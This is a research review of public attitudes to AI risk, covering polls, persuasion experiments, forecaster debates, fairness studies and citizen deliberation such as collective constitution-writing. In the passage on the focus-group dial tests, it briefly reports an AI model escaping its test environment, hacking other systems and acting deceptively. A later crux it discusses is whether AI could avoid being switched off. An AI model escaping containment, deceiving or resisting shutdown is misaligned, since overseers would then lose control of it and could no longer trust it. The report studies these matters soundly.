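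Opinion became more negative in the year between these polls, so a change of mind is unlikely to explain why support for stopping was so much lower in Quinnipiac's. A more likely reason is that Quinnipiac made people choose one option. Nearly three-quarters of the Future of Life Institute's respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development, and over a third must have supported both this and a pause, because the two shares add up to far more than 100%. The first poll might lead a government to stop development and the second only to slow it, although many of the same people could have given both sets of answers.

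*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, uses a better method for comparing policies, asking voters to choose between pairs of options. Voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative offered. This result is harder to dismiss as an accident of wording because it held across several comparisons. But the group campaigns for regulation and wrote the alternatives itself, and respondents in such a poll can't propose their own.

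It also helps when a question states a downside. Quinnipiac asked whether companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if it slows AI development, and 86% said yes. But most Americans want slower development anyway, so they wouldn't see it as a downside. A harder test would be to mention something they might miss, such as an earlier treatment for a disease. That would matter to many people, because half of Navigator's respondents named health and science among the two things about AI that made them most hopeful.

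Somebody also has to decide which models a standard covers, which tests they must pass and who may delay a release. The 86% figure shows strong support for having a standard but offers almost no guidance on these details. Similarly, if a majority opposed biased bail decisions, a county still would not know from that result whether its bail scores should equalise false alarms or the reliability of flags.

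### Polling as participation

Pollsters choose the subject and the possible answers, which limits polls even as a form of consultation. Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues develop this criticism for AI surveys in *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024). They reviewed 44 papers that used public surveys about AI and examined their own attempt to run a survey in six countries. They found that many surveys built Western knowledge and values into their questions, and that researchers were inconsistent about disclosing their methods. They urge researchers to recognise that surveys can achieve only part of what people mean by public engagement.

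American polls are a poor guide to opinion elsewhere. In a survey of 25 countries that Pew published in October 2025, the median share of people more concerned than excited about AI was 34%, compared with 50% in the United States and 16% in South Korea. Some of this variation must reflect real differences in experience and hope. Some may come from translation, because "concerned" can suggest anything from mild interest to fear, and pollsters have to choose one word for it in each language.

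Many of these faults have remedies. Pollsters can publish their exact questions, as all five in Roser's comparison do, and test them with people from the places where they will use them. Polls also have an advantage over open calls and unpaid workshops, which favour people with staff or free time. A random sample can reach people who would never have volunteered, such as a truck driver in rural Minnesota. Without polls, a company could more easily claim that only activists want AI regulated.

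Poll respondents cannot ask questions of their own, hear an opponent's case or find out what a policy would cost, however well the questions are worded. When different polls produce different results, the cause is also not entirely clear, because the dates and samples vary as well as the wording. A pollster can remove much of that doubt by giving two versions of a question, or two accounts of the risk, to random halves of the same sample.

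## What happens when people are shown arguments

Researchers can find out whether reading something changes people's opinions by deciding at random who reads what. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) used this method to test the distraction argument on ordinary people in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Campaigners have compared slogans, and one research institute paid forecasters to persuade each other. Experimenters studying algorithmic fairness have mostly asked people to choose between rules, without trying to change their minds.

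### Three experiments on distraction

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments in February, May and June 2024. Study 1 had 3,000 American participants, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. All 10,800 came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and nobody took part twice.

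In each of Hoes and Gilardi's studies, one group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short opening text. A second group read five about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups' texts would differ in content but not in tone.

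Participants then rated catastrophes, present harms and benefits. In Study 1, participants rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each outcome, which Hoes and Gilardi call capability. The researchers later realised that this question might mix up how probable an outcome is with how serious it would be, so in Study 2 they asked separately about its likelihood within ten years and its impact if it occurred. In Study 3 they asked about capability, likelihood and impact.

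Participants in Study 3 rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than catastrophes, and as more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about the same, perhaps because a scale that stops at 10 leaves little room to rate extinction as worse than widespread job losses.

This table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed people's ratings.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Coefficient | Adjusted p-value |
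|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe: capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| Catastrophe: capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Catastrophe: capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Present harms: capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Present harms: capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Present harms: capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Present harms: likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
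| Present harms: likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Present harms: impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Present harms: impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

### Reading the coefficients

Each coefficient is the average rating of people who read about existential risk minus the average rating of people who read nothing. A coefficient of +0.25 could mean that a quarter of the readers answered one point higher than they otherwise would have and the rest did not change. A coefficient of a given size is a smaller effect on a longer scale. For example, 0.25 is about 6% of the range on a scale from 1 to 5, while 0.31 is about 3% of the range on a scale from 1 to 10.

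A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually count a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect, but about one test in twenty will fall below that threshold even when there is no effect. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, recording them before they collected the data, and 27 were for Study 2. If all 27 were false and the tests were independent, there would be a 75% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. An adjusted p-value corrects for this by raising the original value to account for the number of tests.

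The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. The evidence is strong on the shorter scale, in both Study 1 and Study 3, but weak on the longer one. Scores for present harms also rose in six of seven comparisons, though only the rise in Study 1 is clearly more than chance. Alarming news about AI may make some people warier of it in general.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, where people who had read about existential risk thought present harms would matter less. When each change is measured against the length of its scale, this fall is about three-quarters as large as the 0.25 rise in concern about catastrophe. Its p-value was below 0.01 before adjustment and 0.051 afterwards, which is too close to the usual 0.05 threshold for the difference to matter in practice. On its own, Study 2 would be fair evidence for the distraction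 argument.

When Hoes and Gilardi repeated the question in Study 3, they found a small rise. The unadjusted p-value was 0.45, which implies a margin of error from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4. A fall of 0.42 is well outside that range. The two results also differ by more than would usually happen by chance, so a difference in design may have mattered. Half of Study 2's participants were British, and each participant rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while those in Study 3 rated all of them. Repeating Study 3 in Britain would help explain the difference.

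These experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. They are much weaker evidence about effects on ministers' time or government budgets, because participants spent only a few minutes on some headlines in 2024 and could raise one rating without lowering another. Hoes was cautious in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of" attention to present problems.

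### Messages written to persuade

In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages about AI (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and the least compelling of four messages.

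Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced.

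All four authors work for campaigning or policy organisations and wanted to find out how to mobilise the public behind AI regulation. That doesn't make their ranking wrong, but it doesn't support their conclusion that existential risk is not an effective theme. The method shows only that the theme was less compelling than the alternatives, because someone who found all 18 messages alarming would still have had to reject one in every question.

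Three messages also cover only a small part of what one could say about a theme. The mental health theme did badly largely because of one message, in which a chatbot was "a good therapist" until it made the speaker doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average rises to zero, meaning that people chose the other two as most compelling about as often as least compelling. Different messages about extinction might also have done better.

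People also may not act on a message they find compelling. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own employment with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The jobs theme might therefore bring fewer people to a protest than expected from its winning score.

A consultancy had more success warning people about catastrophic risk from AI after it changed its evidence. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026, in which people used a dial to record their reactions as they listened. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the consultancy replaced the warnings with a real incident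 involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

An actual event plausibly persuades people more than a prediction by someone who sells the product, but this is weak evidence for it. Engagious published no scores or participant numbers. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, for example by admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction, so the incident may not explain the whole difference.

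The July groups also supported all six proposed policies, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government testing and a switch for turning AI off in a crisis. A campaigner who wants those policies may not need to persuade people that AI could cause extinction first.

### Opinions before and after

To measure persuasion another way, AI Impacts informally surveyed about 570 Americans, as it reports in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one argument, and then estimated it again.

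In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. In an early trial of 40 people, which listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates and seven raised them. The organisers think the counterarguments explain the difference. If they are right, a campaigner who tests arguments without counterarguments may overestimate how well they will do in a debate.

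One of the arguments was a dummy that said only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. People rated it among the three most compelling arguments, though it was among the three least effective at raising their estimates. This casts some doubt on ratings of how compelling an argument is, including those in the test of 18 messages. People may have been judging whether a claim was true and forgotten that it was supposed to show a danger.

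The argument from expert opinion did worst. A reader suggested that this was because it mentioned an expert estimate of about 5%, which was lower than many participants' own and so would have reassured them. Participants' average estimate before reading anything was 24%, and their median was 11%.

The way people enter their answers can also affect their estimates. Participants who used a slider changed their estimates more often than others, probably because it is hard to land on the same number twice. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out a much larger effect in one of the institute's surveys of the public. People who gave odds, such as one in a million, put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than people who gave percentages, a difference that makes any argument's effect look tiny. An employee of the institute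 replied that the size of the difference had surprised the staff.

A talk at Harvard University on 11 March 2026 seems to have changed more minds. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey before and after the event.

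| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate of extinction or severe disempowerment | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Mean estimate | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Very or completely confident in their estimate | 17% | 28% |
| Agree that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |

Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same estimate both times, 29 moved up and six moved down. People chose from seven ranges, and the median rose by one range, which makes the change look bigger than it was.

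The people who knew least about the subject beforehand changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have got more out of the counterarguments, but two people are too few to show that. They also didn't ask about prior knowledge until after the event, when people who had just heard many new arguments might have felt that they had known very little.

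The Harvard event had no control group, so the survey cannot separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of answering the same question twice in an evening. In the AI Impacts test, 35% of people changed their answers after reading a short argument, and at Harvard 39% did after an hour. Unlike in the AI Impacts test, the changes at Harvard went mostly in one direction. The talk probably caused some of that, but the audience may also have wanted to please a speaker they had just met. Soares is also a co-author of the study.

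The audience was also unusual. Its median estimate before the talk was about ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023, although the Harvard audience was asked to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded. People who dismiss the danger are unlikely to attend a talk about a book with that title, so the event provides little evidence of how they would respond.

### Forecasters who argued for months

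People who have already thought hard about a subject might need more than an hour of argument to change their minds. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters forecast threats to humanity. They worked in teams, wrote down their reasons, commented on each other's forecasts and revised their own. Since nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, the institute paid bonuses for persuasive reasoning and for predicting other participants' forecasts.

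Few people changed their minds. At the end, AI experts' median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was still about eight times the superforecasters'. The experts' median estimate of the risk that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 was 12%, compared with 2.13% for the superforecasters.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, especially when they were unlikely to be proved wrong. They note in support that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. Those people also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

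The tournament's format may partly explain the result. Participants who commented on the institute's announcement recalled hurried notes, waits of more than a week for replies, and teammates they knew by little more than a username. One had wanted to set up calls to discuss the disagreements in depth. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have held firmer views.

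The groups did not disagree mainly about how soon powerful AI would arrive. Rose Hadshar, who wrote about the AI forecasts with the institute, reports a follow-up survey in which participants assumed that artificial general intelligence, AI able to replace human labour cheaply, would exist by 2070. On that assumption, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' before the assumption and six times after it, so most of the gap remained.

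The two groups' estimates of the danger from AI differed eightfold, but they agreed much more about what to do. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among threats to humanity, both groups gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters thought AI less likely than nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe, so they may have given it more because they considered it more neglected.

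Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the institute tried a more intensive format with 22 people chosen because they disagreed strongly. The 11 sceptics were mostly superforecasters. The 11 concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in effective altruism. Participants read, wrote and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

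The concerned group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The fall was only partly due to the discussion, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates did so because politicians and the public had begun to take the danger seriously after the release of GPT-4. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is not a good explanation for the remaining gap.

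The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. Suppose a concerned participant gives a catastrophe a 25% chance, but would lower that to 6.2% if some reassuring event happened by 2030. She gives the event a 20% chance. To be consistent, she must raise her estimate to 29.7% if the event does not happen, because 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%. Even with a good crux like this one, the most likely result would leave her slightly more worried.

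One of the best cruxes was whether testers would find that AI systems could operate on their own and avoid being switched off. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

The remaining disagreement was mostly about the longer term. The two sides differed over how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. They differed on these questions because sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many steps, while concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out others. When the question covered the next thousand years and included severe harm short of extinction, the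 median estimates were much closer, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the 2022 forecasts with what happened on the 38 tournament questions, out of 172, that have known answers. AI progressed faster than either group expected. It reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, experts had given the actual outcomes an average chance of 25%, and superforecasters 10%.

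Across all the resolved questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, so the results don't show that the experts are also right about extinction. Experts did worse than superforecasters on the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, for example, expecting $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 when the actual price was $7.50. People with better records on the short-term questions were neither more nor less worried about the long term than the rest. The sceptics still have reason to reconsider their timelines because they failed to foresee AI's progress, though not necessarily their other assumptions.

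Some forecasters have changed their expectations without any organised debate. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. Superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The question was about how much AI would change society, not whether it would be dangerous, so the rise doesn't show that superforecasters have become more worried about extinction. But nine months of news seem to have changed their views on AI's importance more than months of argument had changed their views on its risks.

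### Which fairness rule people choose

Researchers have tested whether ordinary people prefer one of the fairness measures that a bail score cannot satisfy all at once. In "Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness" (2019), Megha Srivastava, Hoda Heidari and Andreas Krause showed people pairs of imaginary algorithms and asked which one discriminated more. After each answer, a program picked the next pair to narrow down which definition of fairness best matched that person's choices.

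Demographic parity, under which an algorithm gives the favourable decision to the same share of each group, was usually the best match. Within this one experiment, the preference held for predicting both crime and skin cancer, even when the researchers explained the more complicated definitions.

People may not notice that the rule can force errors even when a county predicts everyone's behaviour perfectly. In the earlier example of two groups of 1,000 defendants, 500 people in the first group and 300 in the second will reoffend. If the county flags 400 people in each group, it will miss at least 100 reoffenders in the first and flag at least 100 people in the second who would not reoffend.

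In a later experiment, people shown such trade-offs did not clearly favor any one rule. For "An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning Models" (2020), Galen Harrison and colleagues asked 502 people to compare two bail algorithms, each fair in one respect and unfair in another. Participants tended to prefer equal false positive rates to equal accuracy, but for every trade-off, a sizeable minority strongly preferred the other option. Even when most people thought an algorithm was fair and unbiased, they did not agree that it was better than a human judge.

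Preferences differ again when people have money to divide. In "How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?" (2019), Nripsuta Saxena and colleagues asked people how to divide money between two loan applicants with different chances of repaying it. Participants tended to favour a split in proportion to those chances. The applicants' race also influenced their choices, and the researchers saw some support for affirmative action in the results. Someone who wants equal shares for groups in a bail decision may therefore want unequal shares for individuals at a bank. This need not be inconsistent, because the questions are different, but a regulator could not safely apply a rule from one setting to the other.

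People also care about what information an algorithm uses. In "Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making" (2018), Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues surveyed 576 people about the kinds of question that COMPAS asks, such as whether a defendant's friends have criminal records. The respondents disagreed considerably about which questions were fair. But the researchers could predict with over 85% accuracy whether a person would call a question fair from how that person rated the information on eight properties, including relevance, reliability and whether the defendant had any choice about it.

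This suggests that people apply fairly similar standards but disagree about whether a particular question meets them. Some of those disagreements are about facts. If two residents disagree over using friends' records because only one thinks they predict crime, court data could bring them closer. Data would not help if they disagreed about whether anyone should stay in jail because of their friends.

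In 2022, Christopher Starke and colleagues reviewed 58 studies of how people perceive algorithmic fairness and found that nearly all of the evidence came from Western democracies. Many participants are paid online workers who will never face the decision they are judging.

Participants may also misunderstand what they are choosing. Debjani Saha and colleagues tested this in "Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics" (2020) by explaining a fairness rule to people and then quizzing them on it. Those who understood the rule better tended to like it less. A county asking residents to approve a rule might therefore win more support after a one-paragraph explanation than after an afternoon of questions.

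## What organised public deliberation has produced

Organisers of public deliberation bring ordinary people together, inform them and give them a task, such as writing rules for a chatbot or recommendations for a government. Since 2019, companies, governments and researchers have done this for AI with groups ranging from eleven people to more than a thousand. The exercises have produced usable rules and some evidence that discussion changes opinions. But the organisers nearly always kept the final decision, and the companies asked how an AI system should behave, not whether anyone should build it.

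### A thousand Americans write rules for a chatbot

The best documented exercise took place in 2023. *Collective Constitutional AI*, a post Anthropic published that October, describes the company's work with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that looks for ways to give the public influence over new technology. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly by a method called Constitutional AI, which uses a written list of principles called a constitution. A grader model compares two possible answers to a prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle. Anthropic then trains Claude to give answers like those the grader picked. Anthropic's staff had written the constitution, and the company wanted to see what would happen if the public wrote one.

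A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who resembled the population in age, gender, income and region. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024), the resulting paper, explains that the researchers could not balance the sample by race because the company did not track it. They invited only people who said they had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. In pilots without this filter, confused participants had submitted nonsense.

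The participants represented Americans who were already interested in AI. Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But even by that measure, the filter would have excluded 42% of the population, and reading and talking about a subject is a stricter test than having heard of it.

The organisers explained on the website that participants' rules would help train a chatbot, and included a page of common questions and answers. They supplied 21 example statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution, to show what a rule might look like. Participants voted on at least 30 statements before adding their own. They did not talk to one another or see examples of how a chatbot behaves. Altogether they wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

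The Collective Intelligence Project then moderated the statements on its own, using criteria it had agreed with Anthropic. It removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything it considered irrelevant or technically impossible, which left 275 statements, about a quarter of the total. One rejected proposal would have barred people with criminal records from using AI. It concerned who may use AI, and the organisers had decided to ask about values rather than the product.

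### How Polis groups voters and scores statements

Participants voted through Polis, a free program that Taiwan's civic technologists had used to consult the public on regulating Uber. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), who helped develop the software, explain in *Polis* how it looks for statements that people with different opinions can all support.

1. Participants see one statement at a time and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass", which Polis records as +1, −1 or 0. Where someone has not voted on a statement, Polis fills the gap with the average vote of those who have.
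2. A statistical method called principal component analysis places all the participants on a flat map, with people who voted alike close together. Polis leaves out those who cast fewer than seven votes.
3. A second method divides the map into two to five groups, choosing the number that separates them best.
4. For each group, Polis estimates the chance that a random member would agree with a statement. It adds 1 to the number of people in the group who agreed, adds 2 to the number who voted, and divides the first figure by the second. With no votes at all, the estimate is therefore one half.
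5. Polis multiplies the groups' estimates together to get the statement's score, which Small and colleagues call group-aware consensus.

Suppose 100 people vote on three statements, and Polis has sorted them into a group of 80 and a group of 20.

| Statement | Agree in group of 80 | Agree in group of 20 | Total support | Cross-group score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | 4 | 76% | 73/82 × 5/22 = 0.20 |
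| B | 56 | 14 | 70% | 57/82 × 15/22 = 0.47 |
| C | 50 | 20 | 70% | 51/82 × 21/22 = 0.59 |

Statement A would win a simple vote, but its score is less than half of B's because most of the small group rejects it. Polis's makers intended this result. According to The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, even one small group united against a statement can keep it from scoring well, which protects people from a "tyranny of the majority".

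More surprisingly, C scores higher than B, although it has the same number of supporters and they are less evenly spread across the groups. One more vote raises agreement by five percentage points in the small group but only 1.25 in the large one, so a statement can raise its score by losing a supporter in the large group and gaining one in the small group. Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) point this out in *The Structure of Bridging* and contrast Polis with Remesh, a similar platform that scores a statement by its support in the group that likes it least. B would rank first on Remesh, with 70% against C's 63%. Someone who wants to protect minorities might prefer the Polis rule, and someone who wants similar support everywhere might prefer the Remesh rule. Arithmetic cannot settle which rule is better, just as it cannot settle the choice between fairness measures for bail scores.

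The raw product also depends on the number of groups. If 70% of every group agrees with a statement, the product is 0.49 with two groups and 0.17 with five. The result therefore depends heavily on how Polis draws the groups, and that part of the method is fragile. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) examined 119 Polis conversations, each with at least 100 voters. Polis had reported two groups in three-quarters of the conversations for which the number of groups was available. The software cannot choose fewer than two groups, so this result does not show that the public was divided.

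Gelauff also recalculated the number of groups from the final votes in 112 conversations, and got a different number in 42 of them. The results differ because Polis updates its groups as votes arrive, starting each time from the previous result, and the published data do not include those earlier steps. Gelauff says organisers should do their own analysis once voting has closed, but does not claim that the recalculated groups are better. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, adds that the mapping method was not designed for the kind of yes-or-no data that Polis collects.

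Blair and colleagues propose treating every statement as a possible dividing line, rather than relying on a single set of groups. They ask whether a proposal has support on both sides of each line, then average the results. In one version, two people's shared support for a proposal counts for more if they disagree about most other things. In their tests, the new scores were much less sensitive to missing votes than Polis's. Participants may notice the difference between such methods. Gelauff cites a randomised trial from 2024 in which people felt better represented by a summary based on voting theory than by one from Polis.

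### From the votes to a trained model

Anthropic's constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so Huang and colleagues took the public's highest-scoring statements until they also had 95. The lowest score among the statements they took was 0.723. Polis had sorted participants into two groups, and a statement with equal support in both would have needed about 85% agreement in each to reach that score.

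*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a law paper, objects that the process was still a kind of majority rule. The 85% shows that a bare majority was not enough, but the objection has some merit because Polis protects only minorities that vote as a bloc across many statements. If blind people made up 3% of each group and all opposed a statement that everyone else supported, the statement would still score about 0.94. The organisers could not have checked for such a pattern by race because they had not recorded it. For privacy reasons, they chose not to analyse the votes by other characteristics.

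The scoring also removed the hardest questions. A statement putting the common good before individual rights and another putting individual liberty before collective welfare both failed because the two groups disagreed about them. The remaining list did not specify which principle should prevail when principles conflict, for example when a balanced answer might spread misinformation. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

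They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions to the grader, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". About half the concepts in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described what a chatbot should do than what it should avoid.

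To test the effect, Huang and colleagues trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions.

| Test | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language questions | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| School mathematics | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Helpfulness, rated by people | 6 points | 8 points |
| Harmlessness, rated by people | 0 points | 22 points |

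The points are Elo ratings. A 22-point lead means that raters would prefer the answer from the model with Anthropic's constitution about 53% of the time, a small difference that was only just statistically significant.

The public's constitution had its clearest advantage on a test of social bias. Some of the test's questions can't be answered from the context given, such as which of two people, one old and one young, had trouble with an app. A biased model picks the stereotype. The model with the public's constitution was less biased in all nine categories, including age and race, and the gap was especially large for disability. This fits the public's interest in accessibility, but the model may have scored better because it declined to judge more often, which helps on questions that nobody can answer. It also declined political questions more often.

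Huang and colleagues gave the models questions from American opinion surveys. Because of that reluctance, the model with the public's rules gave answers that were slightly less like the public's own, among both liberals and conservatives. This is possible because people who hold strong opinions can still want a chatbot that keeps out of politics.

None of these tests directly measured whether the model obeyed the public's rules, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had not yet investigated how closely such a model follows any particular principle. Anthropic also thinks it was probably a mistake to train both models on the same prompts, because some of the public's principles had little to do with those prompts. The experiment showed that a company can turn public votes into a working model with little or no loss of ability, but it provides weaker evidence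 that the model does what the voters asked.

The lasting effect on Anthropic's products was small. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* (2024) reports that the company added one principle from the research, encouraging respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution. Outside experts in fields such as law, psychology and philosophy helped with the new constitution that Anthropic published in 2026, according to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*. Anthropic decided what to adopt in both cases.

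### OpenAI's grants and Meta's forums

In May 2023 OpenAI announced "Democratic Inputs to AI", a programme of ten grants of $100,000 each for teams developing ways to consult the public about how AI should behave. One team, which included members of vTaiwan, tried to link online voting with public meetings. Others built tools for discussion in small groups or for turning people's values into instructions for a model. In January 2024 OpenAI reported that the teams had struggled to reach people with little access to digital technology, and that some had seen opinions change from one day to the next. It set up a staff team to continue the work.

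The next stage dealt with OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. By early 2025 OpenAI was running pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed its models' behaviour and proposed rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, describes a survey in which over 1,000 people worldwide ranked possible answers to difficult prompts. OpenAI compared their rankings with those one of its models produced by applying the Spec. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports 80% agreement and says the participants came originally from more than 50 countries.

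The 80% is hard to interpret because it depends on which prompts OpenAI chose and how well its model understood the Spec. The disagreements are more useful, because OpenAI turned them into proposals for changing the Spec. Longterm Wiki reports that OpenAI adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. OpenAI also released the data, so outsiders can look for disagreements it missed. The participants had more direct influence on a commercial product than those in Anthropic's experiment, but they answered a survey and had no part in deciding which proposals OpenAI would accept.

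Meta worked with the Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford University, whose director, James Fishkin, developed the deliberative poll. In such a poll, a sample of the public answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts and then answers the same questionnaire again. In October 2023, 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States took part in an online poll of this kind about how chatbots should treat their users. Majorities thought it was acceptable for a chatbot to draw on a person's earlier conversations and to seem human, provided that people knew about it. Meta was not obliged to act on the results.

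The philosopher Bernard Reber doubts that any of this amounts to deliberation. In *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2025), he criticises an "engineers' democracy" that offers "improved surveys rather than deliberative tools". He includes Stanford's polls because participants react to proposals but, unlike members of a citizens' assembly, cannot write any together. Reber has an interest in how rival methods are judged, since he helps to direct a project with a company that runs civic platforms. But his criticism fits Anthropic's exercise, and Huang and colleagues themselves suggest that discussion among participants could have produced a more considered result.

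### Panels on public policy

Citizens' panels involve fewer people but give them much more time. Connected by Data, a British group that campaigns for public influence over data and AI, convened the People's Panel on AI in the autumn of 2023, when the British government was hosting its summit on AI safety. The eleven members, recruited to reflect the country's diversity, attended talks and discussions in London around the summit. They then recommended, among other things, an international body to govern AI and a British system of governance with citizens at its centre. The panel had no official standing, and the government did not have to reply.

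Its members nonetheless went on to advise Public Voices in AI, a publicly funded research project that ran from 2024 to 2025, according to UKAIRS's *How to build the AI-enabled society*. They commented on guidance for developers and policymakers and worked most closely on an online comic meant to help people think critically about AI. The researchers also funded projects led by groups of migrants and platform workers, reasoning that the people AI harms most are usually the least represented. They found considerable demand for such work, but complained that the people skilled at it had been left out of processes such as the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan.

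Belgium's government backed a panel of 60 residents, chosen by lot, who met in Brussels over three weekends in early 2024, while the country held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union. They heard from experts, discussed what AI might mean for Europe and agreed on nine messages to policymakers. The government had asked for their advice but was not bound by it, so even this panel reached only the middle rungs of Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation.

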